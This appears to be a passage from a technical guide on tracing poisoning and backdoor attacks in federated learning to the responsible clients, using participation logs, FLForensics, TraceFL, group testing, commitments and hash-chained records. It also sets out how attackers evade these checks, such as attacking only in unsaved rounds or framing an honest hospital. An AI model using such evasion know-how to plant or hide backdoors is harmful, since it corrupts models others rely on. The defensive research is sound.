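If $k$ of the 10,000 shuffled logs contain a client whose score is at least as bad as the real suspect's, the p-value is $(k+1)/10{,}001$. The auditor must redraw the clients separately in each round, because swapping two clients' names throughout the log would only swap their scores and leave the worst score unchanged.

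The test keeps each accuracy change in its original round, so it still works if noise is larger early in training. However, it assumes that step 2 reproduces how the server selected clients. The method of Pejó and colleagues also relies on an assumption about selection, namely that every client was equally likely to be picked. If a hospital joined in round 50, the auditor should draw it in step 2 only from that round on. If the server favoured clients with more data, the auditor should favour them to the same degree. If it chose clients according to how well earlier rounds went, the auditor has to simulate that rule too. When every client takes part in every round, the shuffled logs are identical to the real one, so the test is useless.

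A low p-value is evidence that the model did worse when certain clients took part. It doesn't measure the probability that the worst-looking client is malicious, and honest clients can also make a model worse.

### How often detectors flag honest clients

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on five image datasets with no attackers, so every client the detectors flagged was innocent. The clients' data were non-IID, and one dataset, FEMNIST, is naturally non-IID.

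| Detector | Honest clients flagged, across datasets |
|---|---|
| FLDetector | 32–48% |
| FLAME | 35–44% |
| FedREDefense | 7–26% |
| FLTrust | 11–25% |
| FreqFed | 11–19% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 3–14% |
| DeepSight | 0–8% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0–2% |

The SafeFL-CL results come from the researchers who developed the method, and there are reasons to treat them as approximate. Another version of their detector flags every client whose loss is above the median, which should be about half of them, but they report that it flagged only 1–8% of honest clients. In their tests with attackers, the false positive and false negative rates match the stated accuracy only if the two columns are swapped.

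These detectors all examine individual updates during training, so an auditor with only the run records would have less evidence. The figures are also averages over rounds. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client's update for that round only, because removing clients permanently could exclude honest ones.

The experiments by Jia and colleagues show more directly that honest clients with unusual data can be wrongly flagged. Their first influence score does not reliably distinguish attackers from honest clients with many examples of the target class. Used alone, it wrongly flagged 10–16% of honest clients in most tests. Adding the second score reduced this to 0–3.8%.

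However, the improved method also failed in a test where the attackers' trigger was so small that it almost never worked, leaving no real effect to trace. The method missed all 20 attackers and flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients. This is partly because it always flags at least one client once it has selected any cluster of clients. It first selects clusters with a positive average influence, then flags those whose ratio of second to first score is no higher than the overall ratio for the selected clusters. At least one cluster always meets that condition.

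Other work also shows that detectors can mistake honest clients with unusual data for malicious ones. *SMTFL* identified over 97% of malicious clients whatever the data distribution, but flagged more honest ones when the data were highly imbalanced. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) note that detectors often flag honest outliers and miss carefully designed malicious updates. The honest clients at risk may also be the ones most needed to train a fair model. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes research by Touat and colleagues showing that robust methods can filter out honest clients with rare data, particularly data from minority groups.

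Better detectors may flag fewer honest clients. Domingo-Ferrer, Singh and Blanco-Justicia, in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, report that their method for separating legitimate from malicious updates produced more accurate models than existing detectors did on three datasets. But an accurate model doesn't guarantee that few honest clients were flagged.

### Other ways to accuse the wrong client

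If the cause is unusual but honest data, the client's effect should be present from its first round. The model should also improve on the kind of cases the client treats, even if it gets worse on others. The auditor can check for these changes if the server recorded accuracy for each class.

Poor labels are harder to distinguish from poisoning. In experiments by Pejó and colleagues, both random labels and reversed updates lowered a client's score, so a low score could come from either. An independent expert can relabel a random sample of the client's data to find mistakes. Mistakes that all come from one annotator, machine or software update suggest an accident, although an attacker could imitate that pattern.

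Evidence against an account is not enough to accuse its owner, because an attacker may have taken over the client. A compromised client often behaves normally at first. Its effect may begin partway through the run, together with a new address, a new certificate or unusual reply times. Attackers have good reason to take over genuine clients, which can do more damage than fake ones. In one comparison in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), 170 compromised clients at $100 each lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while 179 fake clients at $1 each lowered it by 1.4 points.

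An attacker can also imitate another client's data, for example by generating synthetic scans of children to make a children's hospital look responsible. The target class then points to the hospital, while the participation record points to a different client. An auditor who finds such a conflict should investigate it before averaging the two pieces of evidence into a single score.

Colluders can spread the damage so that none of them stands out, or make an innocent rival look responsible. Suppose ten colluders in the example run know who takes part in each round and attack only in rounds that include a certain hospital. At least one of them will be present in about 63% of those rounds. The model will get worse in roughly six of the hospital's ten rounds and in none of the rounds without it, so the hospital will probably have the worst participation score. The auditor might notice that the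 model does not get worse in the hospital's other four rounds, and that the six bad rounds always include someone from the same small group.

### Matching the response to the finding

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists what a wrongly flagged client can lose, including its reputation, payments and access to future training. It suggests asking whether excluding an honest client would cost more than leaving an attacker undetected. If $C_w$ is the cost of acting against an innocent client and $C_m$ the cost of failing to act against a guilty one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds

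$$\frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m} .$$

If wrongly excluding a hospital for a month would do a quarter as much harm as keeping a poisoner, exclusion is justified when the probability that the hospital is malicious exceeds 20%. A public accusation needs much stronger evidence. Exclusion already protects the model, so naming the client prevents little further damage, while a mistake could ruin an innocent organisation. If a false accusation would do 50 times as much harm as failing to name a guilty client, the threshold rises to 98%.

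| Finding | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | The auditor can't confirm the fault, or no client stands out after correcting for the number of clients | Repair the model if necessary and keep the records |
| Possible source | One signal points to a client or group, or several signals conflict | Monitor later rounds more closely without restricting anyone |
| Probable source | Independent signals agree, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Exclude the client temporarily, tell it why in confidence, and set a date for review |
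| Deliberate misconduct | Further evidence rules out the main innocent explanations and links the act to the organisation | Make a named accusation after giving the client a chance to reply |

The participation record alone can't justify accusing a specific client, because it contains no evidence of intent. The auditor also shouldn't name one client when the evidence fits several equally well.

A right of reply is useful only if the client can challenge the evidence. The client should receive its own records, a description of the method, the estimated error rates, and enough time for an independent expert to repeat the analysis. The auditor should then include the client's answer in the written finding, and can refer to clients by number until then.

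### An audit from complaint to finding

Suppose the 100 clients in the example run are clinics that trained a model to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. A dermatologist complains that the final model classified three photographs of a rare cancer as harmless moles.

The auditor first checks whether the fault is real. The server's test set contains 1,000 photographs of this cancer, and the model classifies 30% of them as harmless. Two reference models that the auditor trained on public data make this error on about 10%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The auditor also searches for triggers and finds none that the reference models lack.

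The server kept the participation log, the connection log and the accuracy for each diagnosis after every round, but no client updates or earlier models. Participation is a useful clue here because the server's test set contains the affected cases. Before looking at any client's score, the auditor writes down the metric, the baseline and the threshold for further investigation.

Client 42 has the worst score. After subtracting the baseline, the average change in accuracy on the cancer photographs was 1.2 points lower in its ten rounds than in the other rounds. The standard error is 0.33 points, so the score is 3.6 standard errors below zero. At least one client has a score this bad or worse in 160 of 10,000 shuffled logs, which gives a p-value of 1.6%.

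The auditor then simulates the run many times with public data. A clinic that has mislabelled cancer photographs scores as low as client 42 in 40% of runs. An innocent clinic that treats the cancer scores that low in 0.2% of runs, so the likelihood ratio is 200. The 0.2% is higher than expected from the permutation test because honest clinics with unusual data do affect the model. The auditor initially assumed an even chance that a single client had caused the fault, which gives each client prior odds of 1:199. Multiplying these by 200 makes the odds for client 42 about even.

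Client 42 is one of 15 clinics that treat this cancer. The auditor doesn't count this as further evidence, because the simulated comparison already used clinics of that kind.

The connection log provides a more independent clue. Client 42 started connecting from a new address just before round 55, halfway through its ten rounds. Its average effect was +0.1 points before the change and −2.5 points afterwards, and its five worst rounds all came after the change. If the order of the ten results were random, the five worst would all come after the change once in 252 times. Even if only one in ten clients that caused such a fault would show a break this clear, the likelihood ratio is about 25. The odds rise to 25:1, a probability of 96%.

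That is the probability that something sent from client 42's account caused much of the fault. An intruder, a dishonest clinic or a data error could explain it. The operator therefore excludes client 42 for 30 days and sends it the evidence confidentially.

The clinic replies that the new address belongs to a cloud service to which it moved its image archive that week. The auditor checks this explanation by comparing 200 of the clinic's photographs labelled "harmless mole", chosen at random, with the original reports at an outside laboratory. According to the reports, 58 show the rare cancer. All 58 passed through the export program that the clinic used for the move, and the supplier confirms that the program gave both diagnoses the same code. The clinic's labels from before the move are correct.

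The auditor's written finding reads:

> The final model classifies about 30% of photographs of this cancer as harmless, compared with about 10% for reference models. Mislabelled photographs from client 42 probably caused a large part of this difference. A fault in an export program produced the wrong labels shortly before round 55. The audit found no evidence that the clinic or anyone else caused the fault deliberately. No client updates survive, so the audit can't rule out that other clients also contributed. Client 42 can rejoin once it has corrected its labels and an independent expert has checked a new sample.

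## Which records would make attribution possible

The auditor in the clinic example couldn't rule out that other clients had contributed to the fault, because no client updates remained. Methods that use saved updates suggest how much better the auditor could have done if the updates had been available, and they can help an operator decide before the next run what to keep.

### Tracing a mistake through saved updates

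In FLForensics (Jia et al., NeurIPS 2025), the server saves the global model and every client's update in certain training rounds, called checkpoints. After training, the auditor takes an input $x$ that the final model wrongly classifies as $y$ and uses these records to calculate how far each client pushed the model towards that mistake.

Let $\ell(x,y;w)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $w$, which is small when the model confidently answers $y$. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so multiplying it by a small update, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results gives the approximate change in loss. The influence score of client $i$ is

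$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega,\; i \in S_t} \alpha_t\, \nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^i ,$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of checkpoints, $S_t$ the clients in round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ the server's learning rate, which is 1 in plain FedAvg. The minus sign makes the score positive for a client whose updates made the wrong answer more likely. In the experiments, Jia and colleagues first scaled every update to length 1, so sending a larger update doesn't change a client's score.

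Honest clients with many examples of class $y$ also get high scores, so the auditor calculates another score, $s_i'$, in the same way for an input $x'$ unrelated to the attack, which can be an image of random pixels.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first makes $y$ more likely for every input, and raising the second does so only when the trigger is present. The negative gradient might then be (1, 1) for the triggered image and (1, 0) for the random one.

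| Client | Update | $s$ | $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, many examples of $y$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, few examples of $y$ | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

Real scores are noisier, so FLForensics groups clients with similar pairs of scores. It uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups in advance, and divides each score by its range across all clients so that neither score dominates. Among the clusters with a positive average $s$, it then flags those whose ratio $s'/s$ is no higher than the overall ratio, as described earlier. With 20 attackers and 10 honest clients rich in $y$, the overall ratio is 10/30, or one third. The attackers' ratio is 0 and the honest clients' ratio is 1, so the method flags only the attackers.

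### How accurate the tracing is

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets. Most runs had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, but those on fruit photographs had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. Each run lasted 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, with all clients taking part in every round and the server saving every tenth round. They tested an ordinary backdoor, a backdoor whose updates the attackers designed to look inconspicuous, and an attack without a trigger.

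FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 3 of 80 honest clients and missed at most 2 of 20 attackers, or 1 of 8 in the fruit runs. FLDetector, which looks for inconsistent updates during training, flagged 54% of the honest clients and missed 85% of the attackers in the ordinary backdoor test on CIFAR-10. FLForensics has an advantage over FLDetector because it starts from a known misclassification.

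These results are much stronger than anything an auditor can get from an accuracy log, but they don't show that the false positive rate is zero. If a run produces no false alarms among 80 honest clients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

The method needs few checkpoints if every client takes part in each round. In the CIFAR-10 run, it still made no mistakes with checkpoints from 50 of the 1,500 rounds. With checkpoints from 10 rounds, it found all the attackers but also flagged 3 honest clients.

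The example run, where the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, needs more saved rounds. If the server saved every tenth round, about 35% of clients would appear in none of the checkpoints. Jia and colleagues also tested runs in which the server picked only 10% of clients and again made no mistakes, but they saved every round of a much longer run. Even with every round saved, the auditor of the example run would have only about ten updates from each client to judge by. The auditor should also divide each client's score by the number of saved rounds the client took part in. Otherwise, a client with 16 appearances could get four times the score of an equally harmful client with 4.

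### When the tracing fails

FLForensics's theoretical guarantee assumes that the loss changes in proportion to each update, that all clients take part in every checkpoint, and that at every checkpoint a malicious update helps the attack at least as much as an honest one does. An attacker can break the last assumption by attacking only sometimes. When each attacker attacked in a random 20% of rounds, FLForensics missed 7 of the 20 attackers, and the backdoor still worked on 20% of triggered inputs, which could be dangerous in a medical model.

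An attacker that knows which rounds the server saves can behave honestly in those rounds and attack in the others. Jia and colleagues varied how often the attackers attacked but did not describe attackers that deliberately avoided the saved rounds. A server that can't save every round should therefore choose which rounds to save at random and keep the choice secret until training ends.

FLForensics also depends on receiving a genuine target input. Even a model that hasn't been attacked misclassifies some inputs, and tracing one of these mistakes would implicate clients that had no part in an attack. Jia and colleagues propose checking whether $s$ and $s'$ are similar in every suspicious cluster, which would suggest an ordinary mistake. In a test with 50 inputs of each kind, the check correctly recognised 96% of target inputs and 98% of the others. The method doesn't work on untargeted attacks,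 because a misclassified input then looks no different from any other.

### Tracing a prediction through one round

An auditor who has only one round of client models can instead use *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), which traces a prediction through the neurons of the global model to the clients that supplied those neurons' weights. The server needs the input, the local model of every client in the round, and the combined global model, but not the clients' data or any changes to their software.

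TraceFL first finds the neurons that respond to the input and measures how strongly each one affects the prediction. It then calculates what each client's weights would have contributed to each neuron's output. For example, if a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1, client A's weights of 1 and 0 produce an output of 2, and client B's weights of 0 and 1 produce an output of 1. The neuron outputs 1.5 in the averaged model, and A contributed twice as much as B. TraceFL multiplies each contribution by the neuron's effect on the prediction, adds up the results for each client, and ranks the clients by their totals.

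Gill and colleagues report that TraceFL identified the responsible client 99% of the time on average across 30 settings. But they define the clients most responsible for a prediction as those whose training data contain the predicted label. In one of their examples, the model correctly recognises mucus in an image of colon tissue, and TraceFL names the hospital that trained on images of mucus. This is useful for rewarding clients, but in a poisoning case it could lead an auditor to blame the honest hospital with the most examples of the target class. The additional score in FLForensics is meant to prevent this mistake.

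The method also covers only the clients in the saved round. If the operator of the example run kept only the local models from round 100, the auditor could rank the ten clients in that round but would learn nothing about an attacker that last took part in round 99.

### Testing overlapping groups

Secure aggregation prevents the server from saving individual updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) works around this with group testing, which medical laboratories use to find a few infected people without testing everyone separately. The server divides the clients into overlapping groups and receives only the combined model of each group. It tests these models and works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the results.

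In a small example from the paper, group 1 contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains clients 2, 3 and 5. Suppose that each client has a 10% chance of being malicious beforehand, and that each test gives the wrong result 5% of the time. Adding up the probabilities of all 32 combinations of honest and malicious clients gives the following chances that a client is malicious:

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Clients 1 and 4, each | Client 2 | Clients 3 and 5, each |
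|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 42% | 3% | 1% |
| Positive | Positive | 21% | 67% | 21% |

If both groups test positive, client 2 is the best suspect because it alone could explain both results. If only group 1 tests positive, the auditor can't tell clients 1 and 4 apart because they belong to the same groups. The experiments used 15 clients in eight groups of four, arranged according to an error-correcting code to make the clients easier to distinguish.

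The server tests each group by measuring the combined model's accuracy on 100 images and summarising the weights of the model's last layer in a single number. It clusters the groups by these two values and treats the cluster with the highest average accuracy as clean. Some groups therefore always pass, even if every group contains a malicious client.

### How well group testing identifies clients

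FedGT protects the model better than it identifies the attackers. The figures below come from the preprint by Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023). Five of the 15 clients labelled all their images of horses as deer or, in the skin-photograph dataset ISIC2019, all their melanomas as moles. One version of FedGT first estimates how many clients are malicious and flags that many. The other flags every client whose evidence passes a threshold.

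| | Horses classified as deer | Melanomas classified as moles |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6% | 22.7% |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% | 17.7% |
| Only the malicious clients removed | 3.7% | 20.0% |

The threshold version did well here partly because it also removed many honest clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues report its errors as shares of all clients, which makes them look small. In client counts, it misjudged about 4 of 15 on the horse images and 6 of 15 on the skin images, averaged over runs with different numbers of attackers. The version that estimates the number of attackers got between 2 and 3 clients wrong on both datasets. These error rates may be acceptable for deciding whose updates to leave out, but they are too high to justify accusing anyone.

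More accurate group tests would help only if few clients are malicious. In simulations where just 1% of group tests were wrong, the threshold version made almost no mistakes with one or two malicious clients. With five, it still misjudged between 4 and 5 of the 15 clients, because so many groups contained a malicious client that negative tests could clear few of the others.

The FedGT paper attributes some false alarms on the skin images to honest clients whose unusual data made the model worse. It also assumes that attackers poison their data before training and then follow the protocol. An attacker that can change its behaviour could train honestly in the one round that FedGT tests.

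The decoding method is also hard to scale because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of groups. The largest experiment had 30 clients in 12 groups, and a run with 100 clients would probably need an approximate method.

### Repeating the group tests

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) combines these groups with Quality Inference, which scores clients by comparing how much different rounds improve the model. In every round, the server compares the planned groups with one another and with those from the rounds before and after, rather than waiting for chance to form different groups. Each client gains or loses points according to how its groups perform.

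The researchers tested this with 15 clients over 20 rounds. The attackers shifted all their labels by one class. The table gives the average F1 scores for five attackers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | ISIC2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGT, best single round | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| FedGT, repeated | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Quality Inference with groups, repeated | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
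| Comparing individual updates with the global one | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

Repeated group tests with simple scoring rules did better on non-IID data than a basic method that sees individual updates. An operator may therefore be able to keep much less than every update and still get useful evidence. But the average of 0.84 had a standard deviation of 0.22 across repetitions, so some runs went much worse. The attack was also crude and lowered accuracy on every class.

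A backdoor wouldn't show in these accuracy comparisons. If the server stored each group's combined model, and not only its accuracy score, an auditor who later found the trigger could test it on each model.

### The privacy cost of group sums

With the eight groups in these experiments, no combination of the group sums isolates fewer than four clients. FedGT therefore offers the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients instead of 15.

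This guarantee covers only the group sums. If the server in the five-client example excludes client 4 and also collects the sum of the models from clients 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the same round, it can subtract group 2's sum and recover client 1's model exactly. The clients should therefore train again before the server collects another sum.

Repeating the tests weakens privacy further. Xhemrishi and colleagues found that multi-round FedGT was no better than a single round if the groups stayed the same, so they changed the groups each round. Two rounds with eight groups each give the server 16 sums for 15 clients. Late in training, when local models barely change between rounds, the server might be able to solve for every client's model. Designing groups that prevent this is still an open problem.

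### Commitments to client updates

A *commitment* lets a client fix the contents of an update without revealing it. The client hashes the update together with a long random number, sends the server the hash with a digital signature, and keeps the update and the random number. If an auditor later asks for the update, the client hands over both, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, someone could guess a simple update and confirm the guess by hashing it.

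A matching hash proves that the client hasn't changed the update since committing to it, but not that the client sent that update to the server. Under secure aggregation, an attacker could commit to a clean update and send a poisoned one.

If the server saved the global models before and after a round, the auditor can check whether clients sent the updates they committed to. The auditor asks all the participants to reveal their committed updates. If ten clients with equal weight took part, these updates should add up to ten times the change in the global model, apart from any noise the server added. If they don't, at least one client committed to something it didn't send, but the auditor can't tell which. To identify the client, the protocol would need an additional proof that each masked update matches its commitment.

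The same calculation makes it harder for one client to claim that it lost its files. If the other nine reveal the updates they actually sent, the auditor can subtract them from the total and recover the tenth:

$$g_t^{10} = 10\,(w_{t+1}-w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{9} g_t^k .$$

The recovered update can then go into FLForensics like any other. This is powerful evidence, but it also exposes the data of a client that refused to cooperate, so the clients should agree to the rule before training. Recovery doesn't work if two clients refuse, because the auditor then learns only the sum of their updates.

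### Checking that a client trained correctly

A client can also commit to its training data before the run starts, then show in each round that its update results from running the agreed code on those data. An auditor with access to the data can repeat the training with the same random seed. Different graphics cards may round numbers differently, so the auditor should allow a small difference between the recomputed and submitted updates. A zero-knowledge proof could show the same thing without revealing the data, though producing one for a large model takes far more computation than the training.

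Such a check catches a client that scales up its update or returns noise instead of training. It also stops a client from claiming 10,000 examples after committing to 500, though unless someone checks for duplicates, the client could reach 10,000 by committing to 20 copies of each example.

A client can train on poisoned data and still produce a valid proof of correct training. For example, an attacker can label photographs of unripe bananas "cucumber", commit to them, and run the agreed code unchanged. The proof is valid because the update is exactly what correct training on those data produces.

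The commitment is still useful in that case because the attacker can't replace the photographs after someone discovers the problem, so an independent expert can inspect the files the client used. In the clinic audit, such a commitment would have shown which of client 42's labels were wrong before round 55, without relying on the clinic's own account. The clinic would have made a new commitment when it moved its archive, to record the change in its data partway through the run.

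### Disclosing identities in two stages

Operators may not want every auditor to know which organisations took part in a run. They can give each client a pseudonym in the log and leave the list of real names with an independent party. The auditor analyses the pseudonymous records, and if the evidence against one client passes a threshold that everyone agreed in advance, the independent party reveals only that client's name. Splitting the list between two parties, so that neither can read it alone, further protects against misuse.

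The disclosed name shows only who registered the account. Pseudonyms must stay the same throughout the run. If each client gets a new one in every round, the auditor can't construct the participation matrix until the independent party links each client's pseudonyms.

### Protecting the log from the server

The evidence is worthless if the operator can rewrite the log. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each round's entry includes a hash of everything before it:

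$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, \text{entry}_t) .$$

The server sends $h_t$ to the clients after every round. If someone later removes a client from the log's record of round 40, the hashes for that round and all later rounds no longer match the copies the clients kept. The clients should also compare hashes with one another, or send them to an independent party, in case the server gives different clients different versions of the log.

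A hash chain protects log entries from later changes, but an entry may already be false when it is written. In each round, the client and server should therefore both sign a receipt containing the round number and hashes of the global model and the client's update. The server then can't fabricate an honest client's participation without that client's signing key, and a client with a receipt can prove that it took part even if the log omits it. Someone who steals a client's key can still sign in its name. A server operator that also runs some of the clients can create valid receipts for them, so matching signatures don't rule out collusion between server and client.

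### How much storage the records need

The storage for client updates is

$$\text{rounds saved} \times \text{clients per round} \times \text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter} .$$

Jia and colleagues report 15.22 gigabytes for 150 rounds of CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, which matches the earlier estimate of about one megabyte per update. The table applies the formula to the example run for three models: that small image classifier; the 117-million-parameter version of GPT that Gill and colleagues used in their experiments, at four bytes per parameter; and a seven-billion-parameter language model, at two bytes.

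| Record | Image classifier | 117 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 client updates | 1 GB | 470 GB | 14 TB |
| Global model after each round | 100 MB | 47 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Eight group sums from one round | 8 MB | 3.7 GB | 112 GB |
| Ten local models and the global model from one round | 11 MB | 5.1 GB | 154 GB |
| Hashes and signatures for all updates | About 0.1 MB | About 0.1 MB | About 0.1 MB |

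FLForensics needs both the updates and the global models, which take up 15.4 terabytes for the largest model. The records can take much less space if clients freeze most of the model and train only a small set of added parameters. If the added parameters equal 0.1% of the model's seven billion, all 1,000 updates fit in 14 gigabytes.

The operator could also store a compressed version of each update. FLForensics needs only the inner product of an update and a gradient, and multiplying both by the same random matrix approximately preserves it. If this reduces each update to $k$ numbers, the error has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the product of the two vectors' lengths. With a million numbers, each update takes four megabytes whatever the model's size, and the standard deviation is about 0.1% of the product of the lengths. Jia and colleagues did not test this, and a weak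 backdoor could produce a signal smaller than the error, so the operator should try it on simulated attacks first.

### Which records to keep first

This ranking is based on how much each record helps with attribution, weighed against the storage it needs and the privacy risk it creates. It assumes a cross-silo run about the size of the example.

| Rank | Record | What the auditor gains | Privacy cost |
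|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participation log with signed receipts and a hash chain | Proof of which accounts took part in which rounds | Low, especially with pseudonyms |
| 2 | Server's accuracy and loss for each class after every round | Rounds in which the model got worse | Very low |
| 3 | Global model after every round | Rounds in which a backdoor appeared, even if nobody knew the trigger at the time | Low to moderate, since sums from many rounds can reveal individual updates |
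| 4 | Commitments to updates and training data, with the originals kept by clients | A check on anything the clients hand over later | Low until a client reveals its files |
| 5 | Group sums from randomly chosen rounds | A shorter list of suspects under secure aggregation | Moderate, because each sum covers fewer clients |
| 6 | Individual updates | The strongest published evidence for tracing a backdoor to a client | High |

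Individual updates rank last only because of the burden of keeping them. If the model is small and the server already sees every update, as in ordinary FedAvg, keeping them for a few months may be the operator's best choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who breaks into the server after training could read the saved updates. The operator can reduce this risk by encrypting the updates with a key that an independent party holds and deleting them on a fixed date.

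For a very large model under secure aggregation, the operator should save the log, the accuracy measurements and the commitments first, since together they need less than a megabyte on the server. The operator can then save as many global models as storage allows. If each client takes part in only a few rounds, consecutive models are more useful than widely spaced ones, because the difference between two consecutive models reflects the updates of only ten clients.
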